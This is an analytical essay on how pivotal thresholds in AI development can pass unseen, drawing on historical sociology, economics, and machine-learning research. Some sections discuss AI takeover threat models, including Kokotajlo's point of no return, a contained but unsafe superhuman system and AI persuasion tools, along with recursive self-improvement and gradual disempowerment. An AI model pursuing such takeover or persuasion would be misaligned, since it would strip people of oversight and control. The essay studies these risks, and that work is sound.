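# Recognising turning points in AI development that pass without a visible event

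## What is a pivotal threshold, and how can one pass unseen?

A pivotal threshold is a level or condition whose crossing greatly changes which later outcomes are likely or still avoidable. A crossing does not always coincide with an event that everyone can date. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published figures for 13 of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Outsiders learned of the change nine months after it happened.

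Whether the trend steepened is a separate question from whether anything pivotal happened, and several common words blur the two. A threshold is a point on a scale, or a condition that a situation can meet, such as the freezing point of water or a majority in a parliament. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, a text on method in historical sociology, defines events as well-bounded episodes with "a crisp beginning and end". OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 was a public event in this sense, but outsiders could not tell from it that a steeper trend was starting.

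A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a measured series. Because it is a feature of the data, a change in how people measure can produce one, and none can appear where nobody keeps a series. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports his worry and expresses doubt about it, but grants that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

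"Turning point" is a judgement about a whole course of events. The essay *Turning points* (2008) describes a pattern in which a system persists in one state, a single event intervenes, and the system then persists in another. Persistence takes time to become apparent, and the essay concludes that people cannot know they are at a turning point while they are there. In hockey broadcasts, for example, the Canadian sports network TSN picks out a game's turning point, and *Swerve, Trope, Peripety*, a chapter on cultural criticism, observes that nobody can identify it until play has ended.

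A point of no return is the time after which people can no longer do much to alter an outcome, even if the outcome itself comes later. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date that matters for planning is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk from AI, possibly years before any AI system visibly holds power. A pivotal threshold may be a point of no return, but crossing one can also make a bad outcome much more likely while still leaving time to act.

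### What makes a threshold pivotal

Political scientists study turning points as "critical junctures", which *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a given outcome. During these periods, the economic and organisational constraints that normally hold institutions in place weaken, a few powerful people have more options than before, and their choices start a process that narrows everyone's later choices. The period only has to be short relative to that process, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one the following year.

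Two measures say how critical a juncture was. The *probability jump* is the rise in the probability of the outcome, counted from its lowest point just before or during the juncture, together with how close to certainty the probability ends up. The *temporal leverage* is how long the juncture's effect lasts relative to the juncture itself. Capoccia and Kelemen suggest one way to combine the two:

C = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

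Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the probability after it. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Using the logarithm of the time ratio prevents the most distant junctures from always scoring highest just because they are distant.

Their example compares decisions made years before an outcome, which raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, with decisions made hours before it, which raise it from 0.9 to 0.95. The formula's first factor is about 0.33 for the early decisions and 0.05 for the late ones. That is roughly a sevenfold difference before time is taken into account, even though a witness would remember the late decisions.

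The historian Henry Turner's study of Germany in January 1933 provides a real case. In Turner's account, a return to full democracy was already out of reach that month, but a military regime was still a possible alternative to a Nazi one, and the choice lay with about a dozen men. The regime that followed this month-long juncture lasted twelve years.

Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect anyone to calculate such scores. They offer the formula to make explicit what historians already do when they argue over which moment mattered. It is still useful for defining a pivotal threshold as one whose crossing causes a large and lasting shift in the odds of some outcome. A crossing that raises the risk of a harm from 0.1 to 0.6 is pivotal even if the harm never happens. For a recent change in AI, though, both probabilities are guesses and T₁ is unknown because the outcome has not yet arrived, so calling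 the change pivotal is partly a forecast.

A claim that a threshold is pivotal also has to name the outcome it affects. A period that is critical for a country's party system may not change its type of regime. Similarly, a given level of AI programming skill could be pivotal for the pace of AI research but matter little for the conduct of elections.

Scholars disagree about whether a critical juncture has to produce change. Capoccia and Kelemen hold that a moment was critical if wide-ranging change was possible, even if the old order was restored, and that historians who leave out such near misses bias their sample. In *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, edited by David Collier and Gerardo Munck, a juncture counts as critical only if it leaves an identifiable legacy. That criterion may work well for historians, but nobody can apply it to the present, because the legacy is still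 in the future.

A harder problem with applying the idea of a critical juncture to technology is that it excludes tipping points. Capoccia and Kelemen write that "a tipping point is not a critical juncture". At a tipping point, a cause that has been building for a long time passes the level at which the outcome changes quickly. The probability of that outcome had been climbing steadily, so there was no short period in which choices mattered more. The notion of a pivotal threshold is wider and includes tipping points. But if the odds rose steadily, the crossing itself adds little to them, and choosing one date as pivotal is partly a convention.

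### Four ways a crossing can lack a visible event

The simplest way for a threshold to pass unseen is for the change to be gradual. In 1963 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts, and in 1964 that it takes precedence over national law. But as Capoccia and Kelemen recount, national judges and governments came to accept the two doctrines piece by piece, and the doctrines held across the whole Community only from 1979, so there was no single day on which European law became supreme. Software developers have described something similar with AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read weblog, wrote in January that the models of the previous November had improved incrementally "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became solvable. This is one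 experienced user's impression, and Willison presented it as a feeling.

Sometimes a change is sudden and public but its effects appear only later. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, in force from 1958, lets a national court hearing a case on European law ask the European Court how to interpret that law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the provision, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee what it would do. It brought the European Court a steady flow of cases, from which the Court built up a body of precedent. National judges gained an ally in their domestic disputes, and litigants gained a way to challenge domestic policies they disliked. These groups reinforced one another by pursuing their own interests, and over decades a treaty organisation acquired something close to a federal constitution. Capoccia and Kelemen consider Article 177 far more critical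 than the famous rulings of 1963 and 1964, because the Court had a constant motive to make those rulings and could have made them later.

In other cases the decisive evidence exists, but few people have it. Germans saw Hitler become chancellor on 30 January 1933, but Turner's case that the outcome had been open until shortly before appeared in 1996 and rests largely on documents that had previously been unavailable. AI developers withhold evidence for commercial reasons. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that released OpenAI's loss figures, acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish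 its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Finally, everyone may have the evidence but disagree about what it means. When a shop's takings fall for three months, one partner may blame the weather and the other the new supermarket down the road, and only the second thinks the business has to change. The February 2026 bend drew a similar dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, a set of notes on the discussion forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the bend occurred because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the bend shows a company catching up and is little evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development.

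A threshold can pass unseen first because the data is private, and then because people disagree about how to interpret it. OpenAI's bend was hidden until the company published its data, and then the argument over causes began. Disclosure solves only the first problem. METR found both problems together at Anthropic, where much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

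### Measures of AI progress

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. It then goes through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

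*Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures the results of the first training stage alone. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over every token in the test text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, so lower is better. In OpenAI's figures, a fall of 0.156 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token has risen by about 17 percent, while a fall of 0.022 means a rise of about 2 percent. Dividing the newer rate by the older one gives an *acceleration factor*, here about seven.

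Pretraining loss has two large weaknesses as a measure of AI progress. Companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so it doesn't show when a model crosses a threshold during that stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

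Capability scores of that sort come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test tasks with answers that people or programs can mark. A single benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, so the research group Epoch AI combines many into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.0 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at 158.6. It is less clear how much capability a point represents. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* likens the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The spacing between scores depends on modelling assumptions, so a trend that breaks on one scale can be a straight line on another.

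A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's creators, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. It does not mean that the model itself works for five hours, or that it can replace a person for a morning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's update on public models, that time horizons are getting harder to measure.

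Published scores mostly describe released models. A developer's *internal models*, which it uses but has not released, may be well ahead. OpenAI's loss chart includes one, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit.

Developers most want such models to do the developers' own work. *AI research automation* means using AI systems to develop AI systems, including writing the code, running the experiments and reading the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks it with measures that include how much the company's staff use AI agents, where researchers spend their time, and how many lines of code and experiments they produce. Besides saving labour, automation matters because it can reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three steps. More capable models supply more research labour; more labour adds to the total research effort, unless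 a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back; and more effort yields more capable models. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Davidson's open question is whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating if the supply of computing power stays fixed.

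## Why can a decisive change show no sign at the time?

A loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems can go from fading out to sustaining itself without any jump in what the systems can do. A decisive change can also come before its visible effects when customers choose between technologies, when people lose influence over an outcome, and when a neural network learns a new skill.

### Feedback that becomes self-sustaining

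Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the supply of computing power stays fixed. Let S be the level of the software, scaled so that doubling S doubles the research the systems can do in a month. Let R be the total amount of research to date. A simple model links the two:

S = R^r

rate of research = c × S, where c is a constant

The exponent r is the number of times S doubles when R doubles. A low r means that ideas quickly get harder to find.

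Doubling S requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it. But the systems work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter and growth speeds up with no outside help when r is above 1, but they get longer and growth fades when r is below 1.

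The table compares a value of r just above this threshold with one just below it. In both cases the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 1.1 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 11.3 months | 13.0 months |
| Third doubling | 10.6 months | 14.0 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.8 months | 24.0 months |
| Growth in S after 2 years | 4.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Growth in S after 10 years | about 32,000-fold | about 200-fold |

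After two years the two levels differ by only about a tenth. If r drifted up through 1, S would keep growing at its current pace, and only the direction in which that pace was changing would be different.

Measurements of software progress are too coarse to catch such a difference early. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) collects the available estimates. In one of them, Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The second doublings in the table, at 11.3 and 13.0 months, would both fit inside an interval that wide.

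Estimates of r have the same problem. For image recognition, Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and found a median r of 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th of 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and some improvements made after training. They lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing, since past researchers had more of it for experiments every year. That range includes the threshold of 1, so the historical record is not enough to determine which side of it AI software is on.

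People could easily mistake a burst of fast progress for the start of an explosion, even if growth is already slowing. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7, so each doubling of software takes longer than the last. The first takes only a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Today people still do much of the research, and computing power keeps growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that in this more realistic case the loop sustains itself if a one-point gain in models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they roughly estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and they think it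 is rising. They acknowledge that both numbers are uncertain.

The passage from 9 percent to 15 need not coincide with any particular release or discovery. The published capability trend would not reveal it reliably, because the condition describes what would happen if the supply of researchers and computing power stopped growing, but the number of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, by an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A capability curve could steepen because a company bought more chips, or stay straight because a stronger loop made up for a slowdown in chip supply. To separate the effect of the loop from the effect of chip supply, outsiders would need to know how much developers spend on each input to research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on one of these inputs, the computing power that developers use to run AI models as researchers.

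Economic statistics could also fail to show the change. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI software, such as optimising code against a test that a computer can mark. If other skills improved more slowly for lack of suitable training data, AI research could accelerate while growth in the wider economy stayed the same.

#### Growth to infinity is harder than the model suggests

In the simple model with r above 1, S becomes infinite after a finite time, about 16 years in the example with r = 1.1. Mathematicians call this date a vertical asymptote. Some modellers think a curve of this shape could describe a long stretch of real progress, though nobody expects AI to become infinitely capable.

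In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that such growth is harder to reach than these models suggest. The equations assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a developer has to design, train and start using a new system before it can speed up the next round of research. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time.

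An asymptote requires the rounds to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into four years. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit and there is no asymptote, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite and there can be one. Even at the hundredth round, these two schedules differ by less than 5 percent.

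Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve. Suppose a capability measure grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Rising growth rates always lead to an asymptote in the simple model, but in Ord's more general treatment the same pattern could continue for ever without one. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as automation shortened the rounds, settle into steady growth at machine speed, and then level off.

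This is a strong objection to forecasts of a vertical asymptote, but a weaker one to the claim that a threshold matters. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would have no asymptote but would still produce a decade's worth of research each year. For people who have to respond, the threshold that matters most may be the pace at which institutions can no longer keep up, and AI research could pass it while r is still below 1.

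### Lock-in by adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can commit a market to one technology, which need not be the better one.

In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time. Half of the customers, called R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S-types, naturally prefer B. Each customer buys whichever product is worth more to them at that moment and then keeps it. Suppose customers value their preferred product at 3 and the other at 2, and each earlier sale of a product adds 0.3 to its value. S-types start buying A once A's lead multiplied by 0.3 exceeds 1, which happens when A is four sales ahead. From then on both types buy A, so its lead can only grow. If B gets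 four sales ahead first, both types buy B instead. Mathematicians call these two limits *absorbing barriers*, because a process that reaches one never leaves it.

Here is one possible run. The last column gives the probability that A will eventually take the whole market, which is (lead + 4) / 8 until the market locks in.

| Customer | Type | Buys | A's lead | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
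| 1 | R | A | 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | S | B | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | R | A | 1 | 62.5% |
| 4 | R | A | 2 | 75% |
| 5 | S | B | 1 | 62.5% |
| 6 | R | A | 2 | 75% |
| 7 | R | A | 3 | 87.5% |
| 8 | R | A | 4 | 100% |
| 9 | S | A | 5 | 100% |

The eighth sale decides the market, but an observer sees only an R-type buying A, as every earlier R-type had done. The first unusual purchase comes one customer later, when an S-type buys A, and an observer would recognise it as unusual only if they knew that customer's natural preference. Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they near a tipping point, which can give statisticians a warning. There is no such warning in Arthur's model, because the customers arriving just before lock-in are the same random mix as earlier ones.

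The eighth sale raised A's chances by only an eighth, the same as each earlier sale of A. In Capoccia and Kelemen's terms, the eighth sale was a tipping point but not a critical juncture.

In an earlier version of the model, described in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an observer who knows every customer type, every preference and exactly how the products improve with adoption, but not the order in which customers will arrive. This observer can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one. If the products did not improve with adoption, the order would not matter, and the two technologies would end up with roughly equal shares.

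The market stays open longer when the feedback is weaker. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general rule that A locks in once its lead exceeds the S-types' natural preference for B divided by the value that each earlier sale adds. In the example, halving that added value from 0.3 to 0.15 moves the barriers from four sales to seven. The average wait for lock-in is the square of that distance, so it rises from 16 customers to 49. In the 10,000-customer simulations in *Competing Technologies* (2010), every run locked in when returns were at their original strength, but many did not when returns were half as large. When feedback is weak, a market that has looked open for a long time may therefore still be open.

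*Backing the Wrong Horse*, a dissertation on the same kind of choice, adds that stronger learning effects tend to bring lock-in sooner and make the inferior technology more likely to win, and its simulations support both points. The risk of choosing the wrong technology is therefore highest in markets where there is the least time to notice the mistake.

Real turning points are harder to date than those in the model. Arthur's 1983 paper places the decisive advantage of petrol cars over steam cars in the United States between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the time and larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. If Arthur is right, petrol had won before 1900, a year in which American factories still built fewer petrol cars than either steam or electric ones. But American manufacturers abandoned steam between 1900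 and 1904, before mass production gave petrol cars much advantage of scale, so petrol may simply have been the better choice for drivers at the time. In that case, no small event decided the outcome.

Nuclear power is a clearer example, because the early lead came from outside the market. Cowan (1990) recounts that the US Navy adopted light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, to drive submarines, and put great effort into developing them. By the time a civilian market for reactors existed, light water had a large head start. It became entrenched before other designs were ready, even though Cowan reports that it was considered inferior to them. Someone watching only the electricity industry would have missed the start of this process.

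Arthur's model also has limits when applied to AI. Two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the gains from further adoption run out. Customers in Arthur's model buy once and never switch, whereas a company can often move from one AI model to another. Lock-in is more plausible where switching is expensive, for example after a company has rebuilt its procedures and trained its staff around one system.

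### Losing influence before the outcome

People can lose control of an outcome before it happens, much as a market locks in to one product before that product has taken over. Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could become too late to prevent an AI takeover before any AI system holds power, and daily life could look normal in all three. In one, a developer keeps a superhuman system contained but does not know how to make it safe, and competitors who cannot be persuaded of the danger are about to build their own. In another, ordinary AI systems have become so profitable that there is too much political opposition to slowing them down. In the third, AI tools for persuasion have made public debate so tribal that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

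One objection to this idea is that a point of no return does not exist independently of what people are able to do. In Arthur's market, a subsidy of 0.6 to each buyer of B would keep S-types buying B until A led by six sales, while a subsidy of 3 would keep them buying it until A led by fourteen. The point of no return would therefore come later for a rich government than for a poor one.

Kokotajlo's definition partly answers the objection because it refers to the influence of a particular group, the people trying to reduce risks from AI. A stronger version is that influence over something as complicated as AI development probably declines continuously, so any single date is arbitrary. Kokotajlo allows for this too, and adds that a gradual loss of control may have begun years ago.

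Giving each possible response its own deadline is a practical way round the difficulty. If a harm is five years away and an international treaty takes three years to negotiate and put into force, the point of no return for the treaty is two years away. For a measure that takes a week, such as switching off a data centre, it is almost five years away. These deadlines still depend on forecasts, but they are easier to investigate than the question of when everything was lost. The deadlines for slow measures pass first, usually while the faster measures still make the situation look manageable.

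People may remain technically able to switch off AI systems long after they have come to depend on them too heavily to want to. This loss of willingness is less clearly permanent than a loss of ability, because political will can return after a disaster or an election. It becomes a point of no return only if dependence also removes the independent institutions through which people could change their minds.

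#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could gradually and permanently lose influence over the future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

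Each step can be reasonable for whoever takes it. A company that replaces staff with cheaper and better AI systems gains customers, and one that refuses may go out of business. The losses can also spread from one part of society to another, because those who profit from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and culture. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens, and many political scientists think this makes them less responsive to citizens' demands.

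The main question is whether people would let this happen if their AI systems faithfully did what they asked. Citizens with capable and honest AI advisers could learn early that they were losing influence and ask for help organising against it. Voters could tax the owners of AI systems and share out the income while they still had the power. Kulveit and co-authors reply that obedient AI systems do not remove the competition between companies and between states, which can push them all towards an outcome none of them wants. That reply is persuasive for a company in a crowded market, but weaker for a large democracy, which can change the rules under which its companies compete, although it too faces rivals abroad.

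The hypothesis is also hard to test early. Incomes and public services could improve while people were losing influence, so ordinary measures of welfare would not reveal the loss. It would be more informative to measure how much the economy and government depend on people's work, using the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work. Even these measures would be ambiguous, since the wage share could fall because a government chose to support its citizens in another way.

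### Progress beneath a flat score

The cases so far involve changes in a market, a company or a society. A decisive change can also happen inside a single neural network while its test score stays flat. In the classic demonstration, from 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, the kind people use to work out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In one experiment, a network got nearly all its training examples right after about a thousand steps but did little better than chance on new ones. Its score on new examples climbed to nearly perfect only after hundreds of thousands more steps. The researchers named this delayed learning *grokking*.

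In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network was doing during the delay. It had learned to add by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. They measured how well the network performed using only the parts that carried out this method, and how badly it performed without them. Both measures showed the method developing gradually while the score on new examples was still poor. The score jumped later, as a penalty on large internal values removed the network's memorised answers.

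This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to detect hidden progress, but the researchers built their measures after studying the finished network, so they knew which method to look for. Someone watching a network learn an unknown skill would not.

In 2025 Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou found something similar in a much larger system, OLMoE, a language model with seven billion parameters. They compared versions saved at different stages of pretraining and found that performance on some tasks kept improving long after the model's loss on related training material had levelled off. This happened at different times for different kinds of material, so an average over many skills could look smooth even if some individual skills arrived suddenly.

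#### Are sudden jumps real?

A related dispute concerns jumps in ability between smaller and larger language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which small models lack and larger ones have, and which researchers could not have predicted by extending the trend from the small models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

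Suppose a task requires ten correct digits. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per digit, that rises to 11 percent, and at 95 percent, to 60 percent. So as accuracy on single digits improves steadily, accuracy on whole answers stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. This illustrates the argument made by Schaeffer and co-authors, who found that much of the apparent suddenness disappeared when they gave partial credit.

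That finding corrected a mistaken picture of how the models were improving, but the jumps still matter. A user who needs a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits. The steep curve shows when the model becomes useful, but an observer who wants early warning needs the smooth measure, which tracks the gradual improvement beforehand. The observer has to choose that measure before knowing which skill will matter.

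By 2025, the dispute over whether jumps in ability are real or artefacts had a third possible answer, that they partly reflect luck in training. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models on the same tasks many times, changing only the random starting point. Some runs learned a task well and others failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, the proportion of successful runs changed gradually, even though comparing single runs could show a sudden breakthrough. On this account, a jump can be a real difference between two models without marking a size at which the ability switches on. Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so they cannot easily tell how much of a jump was luck.

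Ord's 2026 paper adds an extreme case of how the choice of measure affects what observers see. If an AI system becomes more and more reliable at a task until it makes no mistakes, its average time between failures goes to infinity, while its percentage of correct answers only rises to 100. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between failures. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and the system might still lack abilities that people have.

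Progress can also go unnoticed within the process of building AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider a developer whose training method depends on two procedures, with AI helping to improve only the second. Suppose each procedure needs 1 unit of computing power, for a total of 2. A tenfold improvement in the second procedure cuts the total to 1.1. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 1.01, and AI's contribution seems to have stalled. If AI then improves the first procedure tenfold as well, the total drops to 0.11. Someone tracking only the total would date the breakthrough to that last step, although without the earlier hundredfold improvement the same step would have cut the total only from 2 to 1.1.

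## Do people recognise a turning point while living through it?

In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto argued that people cannot know some historical facts about their own time, however well informed they are. He imagined a witness, the Ideal Chronicler, who knew everything happening in Europe in 1618, even in other people's minds. That May, the Chronicler could have recorded that Protestant nobles threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a window in Prague, but not that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody yet knew how long the fighting would last.

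Danto called descriptions of this kind *narrative sentences*. Van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025) that they refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earliest. They often contain words such as "began", "anticipated" and "gave rise to". "OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026" is a narrative sentence, since it describes one month but is true only because later models stayed on the steeper trend line.

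The argument proves that some true descriptions of an event depend on later facts, but not that contemporaries can never judge importance. Van den Akker points out that a reader in 1965 could have had good evidence that Danto's new book would become a classic, though not the same evidence as a reader in 1985, when it already was one. Similarly, a diplomat in 1618 could have correctly predicted a long war.

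*What did Danto show?*, a philosophical paper, accepts the argument but considers its practical importance negligible, because everyone already knows that an unsettled matter has to wait for confirmation. It also separates two obstacles that Danto's followers tend to treat together. When an animal population splits in two, nobody can tell whether a new species is forming, however closely they study the animals, because that depends on what happens to the descendants. Charles Darwin had a different problem in 1831, when he and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils. They overlooked the scored rocks and stranded boulders that a glacier had left all around them. The facts were already settled, but the two men lacked the concept that would have made sense of them and changed what Darwin saw.

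### A test on two million diplomatic cables

People might be good at guessing what will matter, even if they can't be certain at the time. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Predicting history*, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09 percent, for the official documentary history of American foreign policy.

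To estimate how important each cable had seemed when it was written, the researchers gave it a score based on 22 pieces of information attached to it, such as its secrecy, its urgency and whether it was meant for the president or secretary of state. They then checked how well the score predicted the historians' choices. Their measure of accuracy, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method picks out most of the cables the historians chose and few others.

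The score performed well when the sample contained equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, with an F1 of 0.86. F1 fell to 0.24 with 100 unchosen cables for every chosen one, and to 0.05 on the full collection.

The researchers also built a rough stand-in for the Ideal Chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text and which ones historians had chosen, and tested it on the cables from 1979. Historians had chosen 168 of that year's 321,654 cables, about one in 1,900.

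| Cables from 1979 | Score from diplomats' markings | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Picked out as important | 770 | 200 |
| Of these, chosen by historians | 17 (2.2%) | 27 (13.5%) |
| Chosen by historians but missed | 151 | 141 |

The model's F1 score was 0.14. Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", although they think historical importance can be predicted to some extent.

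The diplomats' markings did contain real information. A cable they picked out was about 42 times as likely as a random one to interest historians later, and eight of the ten highest-scoring cables in the collection concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution. But important cables were so rare that most of those picked out still did not interest historians. Anyone trying to spot the one decisive AI paper or model release among thousands faces the same difficulty.

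The study may also understate how well people could do. Diplomats marked a cable "secret" to control who read it, not to predict what historians would think. The historians' selection is an imperfect standard too. In Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), the sociologist Emily Erikson notes that it rests on the subjective judgement of a few people. Of the model's 173 wrong picks, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct ones. Counting those as correct would raise its F1 to 0.24.

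The model's misses are more worrying for anyone looking for turning points that pass unseen. Of the cables the historians chose, the one the model scored second lowest was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. Its author had labelled it as administrative, and no other cable in the historians' selection resembled it. Scholars now think it marks an important moment in the history of gay rights.

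Shortlisting records that might be historically important is easier than deciding which ones are. When the researchers adjusted the model to miss fewer of the cables that historians had chosen, it kept 80 percent of them while discarding 96 percent of the collection, according to Scientific American.

### What Adam Smith saw of the Industrial Revolution

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, seven years after James Watt patented an improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine. Historians disagree about when industrial growth began, but most think it was under way by then. The historian Wrigley argues in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that Smith and the two other great economists of the period, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, were unaware of the transformation and dismissed the possibility that one could happen.

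They had a good argument that growth would end. Food, wool and the wood that heated furnaces all came from the land, and the supply of land was fixed. A growing economy therefore had to farm poorer soil or work its existing fields harder, which reduced the return on further labour and investment. Better techniques could delay the end of growth but not prevent it. Earlier periods of growth had ended, most recently in the Netherlands. The argument left out coal, which supplied heat without taking up fields or forests.

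In *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr calls the claim that contemporaries were unaware of the Industrial Revolution "patently false". In 1814 the Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the progress of British manufacturing over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". A year later the factory owner Robert Owen wrote that cotton machinery had increased the country's wealth and population and was changing its people's character. Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his main work because he worried about its effect on jobs. Mokyr thinks people who read only Smith, Malthus and Jane Austen get a misleading picture of what others at the time had noticed.

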